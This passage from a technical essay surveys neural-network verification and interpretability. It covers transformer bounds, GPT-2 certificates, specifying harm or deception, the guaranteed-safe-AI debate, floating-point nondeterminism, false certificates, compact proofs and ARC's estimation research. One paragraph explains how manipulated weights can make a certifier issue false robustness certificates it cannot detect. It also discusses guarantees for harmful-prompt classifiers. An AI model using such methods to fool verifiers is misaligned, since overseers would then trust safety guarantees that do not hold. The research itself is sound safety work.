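Setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of the original planes, and values in between tilt the plane from one to the other. One version of the method chooses α by a simple rule, and the other searches for the best value. Liu and colleagues tested both on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. They looked for the largest distance within which the vectors of selected words can move while the answer provably stays the same. For most of the 1,400 tasks, the new bounds were more precise than the earlier method's, but they took more computation. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses adjustable bounds.

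A verifier must also bound the outputs of softmax, and these bounds become loose if it treats the attention weights as independent. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.1 to 0.4. From the ranges alone, the second could equal the first. But the weights must add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.1, so the second is at most 0.4. The first token therefore always receives the most attention.

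Normalisation adds to the difficulty because it divides by the spread of its inputs, and a loose bound on that spread loosens the bounds on every later value. The vision transformers in the competition avoid this problem by replacing the usual normalisation with a kind that multiplies by fixed numbers after training. They also have only two or three layers.

Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but some of these may be wrong. The α,β-CROWN team left most properties with known counterexamples out of this benchmark, so a false report of a proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, where errors are easier to detect.

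### The largest language model with a proof

Verification has been applied to language models as large as GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked, for each of 50 short texts, whether the model's most likely next token could change if every number in the tokens' vectors moved by up to ε.

| ε | Certified | Attack found no change |
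|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

These certificates are not proofs, although the paper calls them sound. The method approximates the model by a linear formula and needs a bound on the error, but it only estimates the error from a few random samples and doubles the result for safety. In an earlier version, which multiplied by 1.5, an attack changed the next token for two certified inputs. Doubling removed the known failures but doesn't rule out others. A separate formula gives a proven bound, but on a toy transformer that bound was at least 75 times as large as the estimate multiplied by 1.5. With a proven bound, the method would probably certify far fewer texts.

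According to the paper, the results for GPT-2's first attention layer don't depend on sampling. They concern which token an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) attends to most. Earlier research had given two of these heads the same role, detecting a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, one head's main target provably stayed the same on all 60 prompts, while the other's did so on only one. Zhang and colleagues also tried the second layer of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), which took about 45 minutes per text and again relied on sampling.

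The most anyone has soundly proved about a pretrained language model on a whole set of inputs therefore appears to be a property of one layer of GPT-2. The exact proofs described earlier cover models with up to 400 billion parameters, but each applies to only one prompt. Qwen2.5-32B, one of those models, has about 230 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and more than 400,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers.

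The sets of inputs are also tiny. According to Zhang and colleagues, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The box therefore contains no actual text except the original, and a proof for the whole box would not cover a prompt with even one word changed.

### Writing down the property

Verification requires a precisely stated property, however fast the verifier is. Some properties are easy to state because the network's inputs and outputs have physical meanings. For example, one competition benchmark checks networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its properties require the predictions to respect the limits of generators and power lines within a tolerance, even if demand changes. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and found counterexamples to six.

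No one can write a formula over pixels for "contains a stop sign", so researchers instead check robustness around a picture that a person has labelled. They can state this property exactly, but it covers only pictures almost identical to the labelled one.

With text, it is even less clear what the box contains. The competition's largest benchmark includes a classifier that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Each property states that the classifier is right everywhere in the smallest box that contains a sentence's paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties and refuted 662 across this classifier and a similar one for medical questions. But a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside a verified box. The proofs also don't cover the language model.

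*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) takes a similar approach to defining "harmful" for classifiers that screen prompts. It describes harmful prompts by a probability distribution over the model's internal representations and calculates how much of that distribution the classifier is guaranteed to catch. With the best threshold, the guaranteed share was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 55% for one based on BERT. The guarantee depends on how accurately the distribution describes harmful prompts, and the distribution comes from examples that people have already labelled harmful.

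"Never deceives" is even harder to state precisely, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what is true, what the listener will come to believe, and arguably what the model represents internally. There is no agreed formula for any of these in terms of tokens or activations. "No prompt of 100 tokens makes the model output this password" is easy to state precisely, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^470 such prompts, and no current method could cover them all.

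### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues made the best-known case for formal guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing isn't enough for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because it can't rule out failures in untested situations. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model.

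In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". To avoid verifying a huge network directly, they propose having a powerful AI write a program together with a proof that the program is safe. A separate short program could check the proof, so people would not need to understand it or trust the AI.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof concerns symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. Proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, for example, would require a model of human biology far more detailed than any that exists, and accurate measurements to put into it. Better AI provers would not remove this difficulty, since even a flawless proof depends on its assumptions.

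Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to the world model, but reply that the model can be cautious and allow for a range of outcomes instead of predicting everything. They add that a system with a narrow task needs only a narrow specification. Engineers already rely on cautious models when they calculate the load a bridge can carry.

*Toward Verified AI*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, suggests another way around the missing formulas, which is to specify the whole system instead of the network inside it. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels, but one can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object, and then work out which errors by the network would make the car violate that requirement. This works for a car because distance is measurable and the physics of braking is well understood. A chatbot mostly affects the world through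 what people believe and do after reading its answers, so an equivalent specification would require a mathematical model of its readers.

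## Does a proof about the equations cover the program that runs?

Dickson's objection concerns the gap between a proof and the physical world, but there is also a narrower gap between a network's equations and the program that runs them. Most exact translations treat weights, inputs and outputs as real numbers. Deployed networks usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation.

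### One sum, two results

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. The smallest number above 1 that it can store is about 1.0078. Suppose the example network receives x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.003, and the computer rounds every intermediate result to bfloat16. The sum entering z2 is x1 + x2 − 1, and its value depends on the order of addition:

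(1 + 0.003) − 1 = 1 − 1 = 0

(1 − 1) + 0.003 = 0 + 0.003 = 0.003

The neuron z2 is off in the first case and on in the second. Since z1 rounds to 1, the output is 1 in the first case and 1 − 0.006, which rounds to 0.992, in the second. The exact output is 0.997. If the output y is one label's score and another label scores 0.996, the order of addition decides which label wins.

Both orders are correct implementations of the same formula. A format with more digits makes such flips rarer but cannot rule them out.

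### The same prompt, different answers

A hosted language model can answer the same prompt differently even if it always picks the highest-scoring token. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits each time, and a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation that depends on which processor finishes first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* therefore rejects the common explanation that answers differ because a GPU's processors finish in a random order and add their results in that order.

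The differences come from batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and their number changes with the load. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up each sum in a way that is fast for the current batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If there is only one request, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor handles whole requests and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Users cannot see the load, so the changes look random to them.

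The effect on the model's internal numbers is usually small. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that batch size barely changes the activations while a model reads its prompt. But when two tokens are almost tied, a small change can alter which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

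Researchers ran four models in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across set-ups. The standard deviation of its answer length for a given question averaged about 9,200 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both figures fell to zero on this test, though small differences remained on other tests. Changing only the server load can also have a large effect. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions.

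### Which function does the network compute?

The weights alone therefore do not determine a single function, because the output also depends on the number format, the batch, the hardware and the software version. To get a single function, one must either treat all these conditions as inputs or build the system so that they do not affect the output.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines what the second option requires. With the model and configuration fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and the same random state must produce bit-for-bit identical token scores at every position both requests reach. The definition does not specify how the server batches or stores its work.

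Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have modes designed for this. Qin and colleagues tested each mode with two implementations of attention. Three of the four combinations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. In one test, the model generated a reply token by token, and a second copy then processed the prompt and the reply. The two copies' scores matched in only 5 of 384 pairs for one version of vLLM's mode. The modes had removed the effect of batch size for some kernels, but not the effects of every other difference in how the server can do the same calculation.

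Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It comes with computer-checked proofs that scheduling and memory management cannot change the scores, as long as components such as the GPU compiler work correctly. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program.

Deterministic kernels are slower because they must always add in the same order, even when another order would be faster. In one test from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with deterministic kernels. Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown for a model with 235 billion parameters, from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds per step with 32 requests. Their system, CoRun, takes 32.6 milliseconds per step by keeping most of the fast kernels and padding every batch to the same size when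 generating text. Its guarantee does not hold across different hardware, kernel versions, number formats or ways of splitting the model across GPUs.

*TAO* (2025) instead allows the differences and checks whether each operation's result is within an error tolerance, so providers can keep their fast kernels.

A deterministic engine still rounds numbers, so the function it computes is fixed but differs from the one in the equations. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy their definition and still produce wrong outputs.

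### Certificates that the running network violates

Rounding matters for verification because a complete verifier certifies an input even if the nearest point with a different label is barely outside the allowed changes. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues against five implementations of the same kind of layer in the PyTorch software library. For each one, they found images that the verifier had certified as robust but that had adversarial examples within the allowed changes when the network ran. Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also showed that rounding errors can invalidate the guarantee, which holds only if the network calculates with unlimited precision and the verifier is reliable.

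Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether more cautious methods, which bound how quickly the output can change, avoid the problem. In the example network, the first layer multiplies the length of any change in its input by at most 2, and the second by at most √5, so the output changes by at most 2√5 ≈ 4.47 times the length of the change in the network's input. At (0, 1) the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the threshold for answering 1, so the method certifies every input change of length up to 0.5/4.47 ≈ 0.11. This is well below the true limit of 0.35.

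This caution does not always compensate for rounding errors. To certify moves of length 10^(−7), the check requires a margin of only 4.47·10^(−7), and rounding errors can exceed that. Murray found false certificates caused by such errors for three image classifiers, even though the certifier was formally verified and did its own calculations without rounding. The certified radii were at most about 2·10^(−6).

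At commonly used radii, Murray found no false certificates among ordinary test images for the three networks as trained, because the rounding errors were too small. But someone who controls the weights can create false certificates with little effect on accuracy. A manipulated digit classifier had 98.33% accuracy, compared with 98.40% for the original, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a manipulated classifier of colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. The certifier could not detect the manipulation because the manipulated networks behave almost identically to the originals in real arithmetic.

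According to Murray, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) extends the problem to the system that runs the network. A network can behave differently if the system adds numbers in a different order or uses a different number format, so a proof that holds on one computer may fail on another.

Rounding is therefore a small risk at normal radii if the network comes from a trusted source, but a more serious one for anyone who relies on a verifier to screen networks from strangers. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, CORA, NeuralSAT and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic, so the winning program's proofs in the 2026 competition apply to the equations.

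### How the competition judges a counterexample

To allow for rounding, the competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the property being checked. Suppose the property is that the example network's output never exceeds 0.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 0.25. This is true, because s is then at most 0.5. But if the inputs may exceed their bounds by 0.0001, the point (0.2501, 0.2501) gives 0.5002 and appears to refute the property. The rules would then accept both one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample.

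With no tolerance, however, a tool could lose points for a correct answer. Its counterexample may be valid in real arithmetic but narrowly fail the check when the organisers run the network, because their software adds numbers in a different order.

The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently:

- The input must satisfy the specification exactly.
- If the network's output also satisfies it exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and any tool that reported a proof is marked wrong.
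- If the output misses by at most 10^(−4), the counterexample goes into a separate class. It earns full points, but the organisers cannot use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

In the example, (0.2501, 0.2501) now fails because it lies outside the box. The point (0.25, 0.25) gives exactly 0.5 and belongs in the separate class.

The organisers always compute the output with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU. This makes the verdict repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule of this kind can make the verdict in borderline cases independent of the implementation.

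### Adding the rounding to the proof

A verifier can cover the running program by adding a bound on the rounding errors. Murray's method calculates how far the floating-point output could differ from the exact real-arithmetic output for any allowed change to the input, and certifies an input only if its margin also covers that difference. It rejected every false certificate described above. The table compares Murray's tool with GPUPoly, an older verifier that can also account for rounding. It shows the share of test inputs that the network classified correctly and each tool certified, with and without accounting for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

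| Data | Murray, no rounding | Murray, with rounding | GPUPoly, no rounding | GPUPoly, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |
| Colour photographs | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The comparison favours GPUPoly, which had to cover a smaller set of changes and left out part of the rounding. Murray's figures depend on error bounds tightened by an extra run of each network in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding affects the photographs most because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and these inputs are large compared with the changes the certificate has to cover.

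In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool certified anything. The worst-case error of a sum grows with the number of terms times the relative error of one rounding. For the 3,072 inputs of a colour photograph in Murray's 16-bit format, this product is 1.5, so the bound allows an error larger than the terms. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray expects modelling this to help. The method so far covers only fairly simple ReLU networks. A proof assistant has checked its theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

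### Checking every bit

Another option is to verify the program's code, including every rounding. This can reveal errors that don't appear in the equations. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

This example comes from a set of 912 tasks on which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers. The tasks ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. On most of the rest they gave no verdict, which is safe but useless. Because some verdicts were wrong, even a reported proof needs checking.

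Quantised networks are a better target for proofs because they store their values as whole numbers times a fixed step. But quantisation changes the network, so a proof about the original does not carry over to the quantised version. Suppose a quantised version of the example network stores z1 in steps of 0.25 and z2 in steps of 0.5. At (0.6, 0.6), z1 rounds from 1.2 to 1.25 and z2 rounds from 0.2 to 0. The output is 1.25, although the original network's output provably never exceeds 1.

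A mixed-integer program can include the rounding exactly. For z1, it needs a whole number c with

−0.125 ≤ s − 0.25·c ≤ 0.125

and a rule for ties, and it then sets z1 = 0.25·c. At s = 1.2, the only solution is c = 5. The cost is an extra whole-number variable for every rounding step. On the unit square, z1 needed no such variable in the real-number program because it was stable, but now it does.

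Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the exact bit-level behaviour of quantized networks as a mixed-integer linear program in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. On problems that both could solve, their method took about a tenth of the time of tools that use bit-vector logic, whose variables are strings of bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) studies this logic for strings of fixed length. Deciding whether a formula in it has a solution is NP-complete, so in the worst case, verification with bit-vector logic has the same kind of difficulty as the search over activation patterns.

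Deploying an integer model also removes the dependence on batch size, because integers give the same sum in any order as long as no result overflows. It makes a large language model somewhat less accurate, as Solberg found with Sable. Some small safety-critical devices have processors that support only integer arithmetic, so engineers have to deploy and verify the quantised network.

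## When does a translation shorten the explanation?

An exact translation gives the same outputs as the network, so it adds no facts about the network's behaviour. If it also has one part per neuron, like the mixed-integer program and the complementarity problem, anyone who could not follow the network could not follow the translation either. This is the main argument against treating exact translations as explanations.

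Form matters even when the information stays the same. A phone book sorted by number has the same entries as one sorted by name, but only the one sorted by name helps you find a person's number.

Some translations shorten the explanation and others lengthen it. The formula max(0, min(s, 2 − s)) makes it easy to see that the example network's output depends only on the sum of its inputs and never exceeds 1. Translating a digit classifier into a tractable circuit made it possible to average its robustness over 2^256 images. But the chain of ten folds, which has 30 neurons, becomes a list of 1,024 sloped pieces. None of the automatic translations produces the best explanation of that network, "fold the interval in half ten times", so a person has to notice the repetition.

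### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If people understand a model, they should be able to prove how well it performs with less work than running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no feed-forward layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

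Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any such model, never returns a number above the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on one model's weights. The run is much longer than the theorem, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64^4 = 16.8 million lists of four numbers. It takes about 2^47 operations and gives the exact accuracy. Lists of ten numbers would require about 10^18 inputs.

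Shorter proofs rely on how the model works. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, almost regardless of which number comes last in the list. In the list 5, 9, 2, 7, the 9 gets about 92% of the attention. The output circuit raises each number's score in proportion to the attention it received, so 9 scores highest.

Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof can skip most of the cases. To show that the model is right on 5, 9, 2, 7, it only needs to check lists that end in 7, contain a 9, and use at most one other number from the list, such as 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7. The proof therefore covers combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also assumes the worst-case order for each list, which lowers the proved accuracy to 95.3% but cuts the work by a factor of about four million. Most of this saving requires little knowledge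 of what the model learned, because the averaging argument applies to any one-layer transformer of this kind.

A proof that checks only pairs of numbers requires more understanding of the network. It treats every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them. This exaggeration makes little difference because such numbers get little attention.

It also helps to know which effects are large. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 or −10 to a score, depending on the largest number in the list, and another part adds the opposite amount plus an error between −1 and 1. The total is never below −1. Bounding the two parts separately gives a lower bound of −10 − 11 = −21, because it ignores that the large effects cancel. If we first move the second part's average effect into the first, the bound becomes −1. Without this step, the proved accuracy falls by half, as the table shows.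 The table's last column counts the numbers one would still have to measure to describe the model completely, assuming the explanation is right. For brute force, that is a score for each of 64 answers on each of 2^24 lists.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
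| Pairs of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Pairs, without separating the average effects | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Pairs, with a simplified attention circuit | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| The same, with the cheapest bound on the attention error | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and tested the approach on another 604 models that take lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of equal length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better, so a bound can be used to grade an explanation. But even for the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation.

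### Small errors that add up

One hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it shows that the errors can't all have the same sign. The gap between the typical and worst case grows much faster over several multiplications.

This is the main obstacle that Gross and colleagues found. The attention scores in their models come from multiplying four matrices. After they removed the part of each matrix that they could explain, the remainders looked like noise. The product of these remainders is the error in the explained scores, and the important quantity is the largest difference this error can make between two numbers in the list. The table lists that difference for one model, along with several upper bounds on it. For comparison, raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 7 in the same units.

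| How to find the largest error | Result | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them, then use the product's largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the sizes of the four matrices (root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is too small to make the model confuse 8 with 9. The last bound is loose enough to allow it to confuse 0 with 63, which makes the proof worthless. Computing the true error requires multiplying the matrices, which is the work a short proof is meant to avoid. Bounding the effect of each row separately gives a bound of 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices. The version that multiplies none of them gives 97.

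The remainders have some structure, since random matrices with similar entries give an error of about 1.31, well below 1.85. Even so, Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, or none that people could understand, why such errors don't accumulate. If they are right, a proof for a deep network would have to be long no matter how well people understood the network's main algorithm.

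### A layer of neurons as an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to a feed-forward layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Their model has 512 ReLU neurons and adds two numbers modulo 59 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 59), so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Each neuron works mostly with one frequency k, a multiple of 2π/59, and has its own angle φ. For inputs a and b, it outputs roughly ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)), apart from a factor that all neurons with that frequency share. It then adds this output, multiplied by cos(kc + 2φ), to the score of each possible answer c. The angles of the neurons are spread almost evenly around the circle, so their total is close to the integral

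∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The cosine on the right is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve, and the formula replaces the whole group.

Yip and colleagues tried every input and found that the neurons' total differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. They could prove only that the difference was at most 48% to 70% when they used the weights alone, in time proportional to the size of the layer. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the layer's output, but it doesn't prove that the model is accurate. The rectangles add too much where they are packed too densely and too little where they are sparse. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently, so the bound they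 proved is much larger than the difference they measured.

### Estimates instead of proofs

If errors without structure usually cancel, one can assume that they do and accept an estimate instead of a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has taken this approach. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as one could by averaging its outputs on random inputs for the same computing time.

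Structure helps most with rare events. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the alarm is then 10^(−18). Estimating it by sampling the alarm directly would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the three conditions separately and multiplying the results takes about three million.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry a description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer. The description consists of averages, variances and similar quantities of higher order called cumulants. A simple version works on the example network. If both inputs follow the standard normal distribution, s has mean 0 and variance 2, and textbook formulas give averages of 0.5642 for z1 and 0.1996 for z2. The sum entering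 the last neuron therefore averages

0.5642 − 2·0.1996 = 0.1650,

and its variance is 0.174. If we pretend that this sum is also normally distributed, the output should average 0.262. The true average is 0.215.

The estimate is poor because a sum of two ReLU outputs is far from normal. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of terms, so the result is closer to normal. The higher cumulants correct much of the remaining error. For random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling across a very wide range of amounts of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

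Those networks were untrained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case of a proof by induction and leaves trained networks for later work. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments that estimated the probability of rare outputs in trained transformers with one to four layers.

Training creates structure that violates the assumption of random cancellation, so an estimator needs information about that structure. A researcher at ARC acknowledged in 2026 that the organisation did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has not clearly defined the "mechanistic" estimates it wants, except that they must never rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

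### Ten parameters, 32 and 432

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* reported that the largest model anyone had completely understood in its collection of small trained networks had 32 parameters. The models do tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC measures understanding in bits of surprise. Each check in an explanation that could easily have turned out otherwise adds bits to the total, and so does any part of the model's accuracy that the explanation leaves unexplained. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

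ARC's explanation of a ten-parameter model that takes two numbers as input lists the model's six linear pieces. In four of them, the sizes of the coefficients guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2^11, which leads to an error on about one input in 13,000. The checks take 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 bits for the first four pieces and 22 bits for the near-equalities. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much information as training put into the model.

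An exact translation can fully explain a network, at least one with ten parameters. ARC would not accept the same method for much deeper models, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. The checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain, making the explanation longer than the network.

For the model with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every piece. The next model it studied closely has 432 parameters and takes ten numbers as input. ARC found clear roles for five of the model's 16 neurons, one of which tracks the largest number so far. ARC could not turn these findings into a good estimate of the model's accuracy, which is 95.3%.

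### One function, two mechanisms

A short formula can also leave out how the network gets its answer. The example network computes ReLU(ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1)). The network

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − s) − ReLU(s − 1)),

which comes from writing exclusive-or as two clauses, gives the same output for all real inputs. Both have three neurons, and both contain ReLU(s − 1). Forcing one neuron to output zero shows the difference.

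| Change | Input | Example network | Clause network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(s − 1) set to zero | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| the other first-layer neuron set to zero | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The formula max(0, min(s, 2 − s)) translates both networks exactly but predicts none of these differences. A mixed-integer program with one set of constraints per neuron predicts them, but is as long as the network. A translation may therefore be able to simplify the function only by discarding the mechanism.

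Two networks that compute the same function give the same output for every input, so input-output tests can't distinguish them. With three neurons, we can see the difference in the weights. In a large network, researchers have to intervene on parts or measure what each part contributes.

The modular addition model shows that outputs can be misleading about which algorithm a model uses. Researchers had found two algorithms for modular addition, called "clock" and "pizza". In the clock algorithm, the score of answer c is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)). In the pizza algorithm, this score is also multiplied by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. Yip and colleagues studied a model that was supposed to use pizza, but the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in its scores and the pizza formula for only 86%.

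Each ReLU is the sum of two parts, x/2 and |x|/2. For the scores that came from the |x|/2 part, the pizza algorithm accounted for 99% and the clock algorithm for 85%. The neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which raises the correct answer's score where the pizza factor is close to zero. The model therefore runs the pizza algorithm with a correction, and their sum looks like the clock algorithm.

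*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes an algorithm for estimating whether two models share an interpretation and gives conditions based on how similar the models' internal representations are.

Finished weights may not always be enough to recover how a network works. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can extract anything from its code except what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, no efficient translation would reveal its original mechanism. ARC therefore hopes to record structure as it forms during training.

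### What makes an explanation good?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations, citing two research teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They consider an explanation of a network valid if it refers to real parts of the model, follows a causal chain step by step and makes testable predictions. Among valid explanations, they prefer those that are accurate, simple and successful on new data, and that connect many observations. They add that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve its balance of accuracy against complexity.

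Exact translations are all accurate within their scope, so we can't rank them by accuracy. For example, the matrix y·xᵀ/‖x‖² is simple and maps one prompt's input x exactly to its output y, but it has no causal content and fails on new prompts.

Simplicity is harder to apply because there are several ways to measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The list of pieces for the chain of folds is far more complex than the network by the first two measures, but barely more complex by the third, because a short program can produce the list from the network. The claim that a translation changes nothing is therefore almost true by the third measure, but that measure ignores the time a reader or a computer needs to use the result.

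Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. An explanation that omits something important leads to a loose bound, and one that includes every detail leads to a long proof. However, Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into the models. They first investigated the weights in the ordinary way, then used the proofs to test what they had found.

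ARC, by contrast, wants an algorithm to read the explanation and produce estimates from it. It expects that a full explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. By that standard, a 5,900-node circuit for a digit classifier is a good explanation if a program can use it to calculate how the classifier behaves. A person who wants to know how the classifier recognises a zero would still need a shorter explanation.
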